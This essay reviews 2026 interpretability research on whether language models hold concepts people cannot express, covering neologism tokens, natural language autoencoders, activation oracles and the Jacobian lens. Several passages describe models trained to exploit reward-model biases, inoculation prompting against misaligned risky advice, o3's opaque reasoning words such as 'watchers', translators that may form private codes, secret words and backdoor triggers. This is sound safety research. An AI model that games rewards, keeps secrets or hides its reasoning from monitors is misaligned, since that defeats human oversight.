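Almost all the concepts in these studies came from people. For the seven simple concepts and the five from AxBench, researchers started with an English description, used it to generate training answers, and then trained a new word to make the model answer that way. This makes the results easy to check, but all twelve concepts were already in H, so success is evidence that a new word can control the model, not that the model has concepts unfamiliar to people.

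The descriptions count against the strong thesis that existing words can't express what a model has learned, at least for these concepts. For four of the seven, the long description controlled Gemma at least as well as the new word did, so the new word's only advantage was being shorter.

A better test would start from behaviour that nobody can describe. Schut and colleagues found their chess concepts by comparing plans that AlphaZero preferred with plans it rejected, and neologism learning needs the same kind of pairs. Researchers could collect pairs of answers that a model consistently ranks in a way people can't explain, train a word on them, and ask the model to describe it. They could then test whether the description helps people predict how the model ranks new pairs. Plug-in evaluation can't replace this last step, because if "lack" really is a machine-only synonym, it passes the test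 on a model even though people learn nothing from it.

Such an experiment might fail even if the word had captured a real concept. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt acknowledges that he and his colleagues don't know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned. He suggests that models may do this less well when a concept isn't closely tied to particular words, as is likely with an unfamiliar concept.

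### Learning a word from its definition

People often learn a word from a definition instead of examples. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tried this with a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. They collected several definitions of a term, replaced every occurrence of the term with a new token, and trained the token's embedding to make the definitions easier to predict.

One of their terms was "recasting", a technique in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. If a pupil says "she like reading", the teacher might reply, "She likes reading. What kind of books?" The researchers asked the model to use the technique in 306 short exchanges:

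| How the prompt referred to recasting | Recasts when there was a mistake | Recasts when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| New token | 62% | 41% |
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 42% |
| "Recasting" with all the definitions | 94% | 82% |

When the prompt contained only the ordinary word, the model usually pointed out mistakes openly. With the full definitions in the prompt, it recast nearly everything, including sentences that were already right. It also asked a follow-up question only 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the new token. So a new word can be useful even when people already have a good one, if the model responds poorly to the old one.

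The results for "hallucinations", meaning confident false answers, were less impressive. Using the new token in place of the word to tell the model not to hallucinate cut false answers from 28.7% to 21.9%. But correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. The ordinary word had much the same effect. A model can apparently have the concept of a hallucination without being able to identify which of its own answers are hallucinations.

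Sastre and Rosá also made up a landmark, the Austral Tower in Montevideo, and trained a token on a 35-page article about it. The model then treated the token as a famous tower in Uruguay and could joke and draw analogies about it, but it often got the names, dates and heights wrong. With a token for the Eiffel Tower, the model answered accurately, since it already contained the facts. A new embedding seems to point well to what a frozen model already contains, but it doesn't store new information well. That limits what people can teach a model with it, but matters less for naming a concept the model already has.

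A student comparison of training methods, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words steered a model better than LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. Both methods used the same data and settings, which may have suited one more than the other. When asked to explain a new word, the model sometimes made up more new words, which doesn't help the person asking.

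### Words that steer and words that classify

Someone who understands the word "reckless" can follow a request for reckless advice and recognise such advice when they see it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found that a model may not be able to do both with a newly trained word. In a pilot study on two small Qwen models, they trained words in the usual way, with requests like "Give me a brell answer". They then asked the models whether new answers showed the trait the word stood for, and which of two answers showed it more. The words fell short of the researchers' pass marks in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training penalty. Words trained directly on such questions almost always passed.

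Words of this second kind had the opposite weakness. In larger models, they let the model recognise dangerous sports or financial advice with at least 93% accuracy. But when one of these words was the whole system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), it had little effect on what the model wrote. A plain English instruction multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by at least 50, while the new word multiplied them by two to five on Qwen and had no effect on Gemma. The word might have worked better inside a full request, but these results make it risky to infer understanding from steering alone. They also fit Freiesleben's view that representing a concept takes both coactivation and a functional role.

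Africa and Holmes wanted to use the new words in a safety technique called inoculation prompting. Developers sometimes have to train a model on data that includes bad behaviour. If a system prompt asks for that behaviour during training, the model learns to associate the behaviour with the prompt, and misbehaves less once the prompt is removed. But a user can bring the behaviour back by typing a similar prompt. Africa and Holmes used a new word as the prompt and deleted it after training, so that nobody could type it. In one test on sports advice, the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a standard version of the technique, and 0.1% of the time after theirs. The method failed when the bad behaviour was harassment or agreeing with users' mistakes.

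They also compared the model's activations under the new word with its activations under about 1,040 typed prompts, including the model's own synonyms for the word. On the sports and finance tasks, none of the typed prompts produced activations close to those under the new word. But the researchers had trained the word to stand for dangerous advice about sports or money, which anyone can understand. So failing to find a prompt that reproduces a state doesn't show that the state represents an alien concept that people can't describe.

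In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a new token its meaning more naturally, by training a whole model on documents that used it. The documents described a "quarantine" mode in which AI systems could misbehave, but behaved normally elsewhere. The researchers then trained the model on risky advice with a system prompt that placed it in this mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents, though ordinary inoculation prompting worked better.

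Here the new token picked up associations, as words do, and its meaning spread to related English words. The rate rose to 51% when the system prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" without the token, and to 43% when it mentioned "simulation mode". In related experiments with reinforcement learning, the model often still behaved badly when told it was *not* in the special mode.

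## Translating internal states into ordinary language

Describing a model's activations in ordinary English would spare people from learning new words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description might capture any concept. Researchers have trained models to describe any activation in text and to rebuild the activation from that text, so they can now test how much of the activation a description captures.

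### Turning an activation into English and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does the same job as a sparse autoencoder but uses a passage of English instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three Claude models. Each NLA has two parts, both adapted from the model under study:

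1. The verbalizer takes in an activation h where it would normally take in a word's embedding, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces ĥ, its estimate of the original activation.

Training rewards both parts for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

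FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. Training on the summaries alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

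The NLA's descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the replies.

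The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So the edited words corresponded, at least roughly, to something that affected the rhyme.

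In another test, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models (models that score answers during training), then trained it to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA's descriptions did mention that idea, and agents with an NLA could work out the cause without seeing the training data. An English phrase can therefore describe something that a fixed list of features leaves out.

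### What the words leave out

The score measures distance between activations, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that English can express 70% of what a model represents. Two activations can be close and still differ in an important way.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 for a text about medicine and −2 for a text about law. The second is 1 if the model represents the conversation as a test and −1 if it doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0), and every activation is at a squared distance of 2² + 1² = 5 from it. If the descriptions always give the topic but never mention testing, the reconstructor can get the first number right and guess 0 for the second. The squared error is then 1, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The descriptions score well even though they leave out whether the model represents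 the conversation as a test.

The real FVE scores are also a poor guide to how informative the descriptions are. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained facts the researchers expected to find in the activations. The three models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result is a good reason not to rank NLAs by FVE alone.

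A low score doesn't show that a concept is inexpressible, either. The verbalizer may produce a poor description, the reconstructor may interpret it poorly, or 500 tokens may be too few. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, training the two together for a day and a half raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Much of what the first descriptions failed to convey must therefore have been expressible in text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked more closely at what goes missing. They trained NLAs for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and suggest three reasons why a description might lack useful information:

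- **The activation doesn't contain it.** Their NLAs did not get better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, however the researchers changed the training. A single activation may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.
- **Training doesn't reward it.** After the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. The method of solution may matter to people while making little difference to the distance between activations.
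- **The NLA hasn't learned to report it yet.** Some models had been trained to keep a secret word, and the NLAs kept getting better at revealing it for most of training.

None of these reasons involves a concept that English can't express. A better translator can also find information that an earlier one missed. The original kind of NLA reads a single layer. It revealed some of the secret words more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. When Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA to read many layers at once, it recovered those words more often.

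The researchers also found that a model can be unable to report something that ordinary words can express. They asked Qwen to estimate a blogger's age group, when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, first from the texts and then from only NLA descriptions of its own activations on those texts. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. It seems to have represented these facts without being able to give them when asked.

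Researchers could test whether the missing part of an activation matters by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and letting the model continue. If the model wrote the same things as before, the missing part would probably be unimportant for that text. If its behaviour changed, they would know the description had left out something important, but not whether a better one could include it.

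### A good reconstruction from a false description

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a description was true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the reconstructor only needs enough information to tell which activation a description came from. Suppose the verbalizer describes every activation about coffee as "a text about Tuesdays", and the reconstructor learns to turn that phrase back into the coffee activation. The reconstruction score would be excellent, but the description would mislead everyone who read it. This is a more serious version of the problem with machine-only synonyms such as "lack", because the two parts of an NLA are trained together and can settle on a private code.

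Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so the NLAs probably weren't relying on spelling, word order or exact phrasing. But these tests wouldn't catch the coffee code, since the reconstructor might produce the same activation from "un texte sur les mardis" as from "a text about Tuesdays".

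A reader who wasn't trained with the verbalizer would notice a private code, because she would expect a text about Tuesdays and find one about coffee. The researchers used separate models to read the descriptions and answer questions about them, and the answers improved over training, so the NLAs can't be using a private code for everything. But some of the gains were small. On one test for Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%.

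The descriptions also contain many plain errors. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking whether any particular claim was true.

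Claims about what a model believes are much harder to check than claims about the text, which readers can compare with the text itself. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. When they added the resulting direction to the activation, the model gave odd answers more often. They take this as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could instead represent the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular answer, and would respond to the same edit. I think they are right that the edit doesn't justify the word "belief", but it does show that the description identified something relevant to the choice, which reconstruction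 alone could not show.

An NLA's initial training is a bigger problem for anyone looking for unfamiliar concepts. The first training examples are Claude's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about", so the verbalizer learns to describe everything in terms Claude already uses. It will write fluent English about any activation, including one for which people have no adequate concept. The result might resemble Claude's textbook account of how it adds, which was clear and familiar but did not describe what the model had done.

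Even when a model writes in English, its words may not have their usual meanings. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a joint study with examples from the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, which used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers" in ways that often made little sense in standard English. A reader could easily misunderstand such a passage or wrongly dismiss it as nonsense. To translate it, researchers would have to collect many uses of a word, propose a meaning, and check whether that meaning predicts what the model does next. The same caution applies to NLAs, because their training rewards reconstruction rather than normal usage, and their writing got worse as training went on.

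### Asking a model about an activation

An NLA's description may leave out what a researcher wants to know. Researchers can instead train a model that takes an activation as input and answers questions about it, such as "What language is this text in?" For their method, LatentQA, Pan and colleagues collected activations from conversations in which an instruction had set some fact in advance, such as that the assistant would talk about quantum mechanics, and trained a model to answer questions about that fact. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that they answer better if they are first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the text that led to an activation.

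Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles from Opus 4.6 and ran into several problems. Rewording a question slightly could move the scores up or down by 10%. Some oracles trained on two or three million passages ignored the question and tried to reproduce the earlier text. Others confidently made things up. When the researchers asked one why an assistant had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, it replied with an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. The training used only one narrow set of questions, so better oracles may be possible.

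A question also gives the oracle a hint. If a researcher asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle can guess from the question that the answer is probably yes. The NLA's mentions of Russian were better evidence because nobody had brought up the subject.

Like probes, activation oracles can find only what researchers have thought to look for, so they provide little evidence about whether a model has unfamiliar concepts. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript.

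### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, instead of training a translator.

They nudge each number in an activation slightly and work out how the model's final activations change, both at that position and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

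J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that normally turns final activations into token scores gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that lies strongly along the "spider" direction tends, over many contexts, to make the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. Averaging is essential because, on a single prompt, the same activation might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that prompt.

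Researchers read an activation with this Jacobian lens, or J-lens, by listing the tokens with the highest scores. They test whether a token matters by swapping its score with another token's. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 0.5, 4). The scores are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", and swapping them changes the activation to (0.5, 3, 4), leaving the third number the same.

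Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

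At any one position, only about 25 of these directions are usually meaningfully active. The researchers use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from so few directions. To find the J-space part of a real activation, they look for the combination of a few directions that comes closest to it. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

To find out whether this small part has a special role, they built directions for whole concepts without using the lens, split each one into its J-space part and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part separately:

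| Task | Share of the concept direction in J-space | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model had been told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question with a hidden step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the first task, a trial succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the expected new answer had to rank first. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell from 5% to zero on the first task and from 28% to 6% on the second.

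The first result follows partly from the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. The second is more surprising, since nothing in the method requires hidden steps of reasoning to use those directions. It also shows why the 20–40% of the variance that an NLA misses could matter. If less than a tenth of the variance can influence an answer this much, the missing part may include something crucial.

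### What lies outside J-space

More than 90% of the variance in the model's activations lies outside J-space. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that comparing J-space with everything else could help show how much of a model's internal organisation is open to direct verbal access. That is a good question about the model, but how much of that organisation people could describe is a separate question.

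For the first task, the researchers built the concept directions in the table by asking the model to talk about named concepts, and about 93% of each direction was still outside J-space. People have words for all these concepts, so being outside J-space can't mean being beyond human vocabulary.

Two more experiments show that models use familiar information without relying on J-space. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

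The other experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines. Line length is an ordinary concept, and the model can evidently use it with or without J-space.

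Removing the most active J-space directions gave a similar result. The model judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it became much worse at translating, summarizing and answering questions with unstated intermediate steps. So J-space seems to matter most when the model has to use information in a new way, and much less for routine processing.

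Some of what lies outside J-space is mundane. When Gurnee and colleagues compared it with features from sparse autoencoders, the features that didn't line up with J-space were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. The lens also misses some familiar concepts because it has one direction per token. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether the model was answering a question about spiders or had just read one.

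This restriction to existing tokens also makes the J-lens a poor tool for finding unfamiliar concepts in J-space. If the model had such a concept, the lens could show it only as a mixture of words people already use. Gurnee and colleagues find positions where the top words make no sense to them, and they don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts that take more than one token to name, or real content they failed to recognise. An NLA could help distinguish these possibilities because it can write whole phrases, but it might also produce a plausible explanation of noise.

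A model may also use information that it can't put into words by any of these methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when researchers can detect it by other means. But the trigger could be as simple as a particular phrase, which anyone could understand once they had found it. A failed translation therefore can't establish that a concept is alien in the strict sense.
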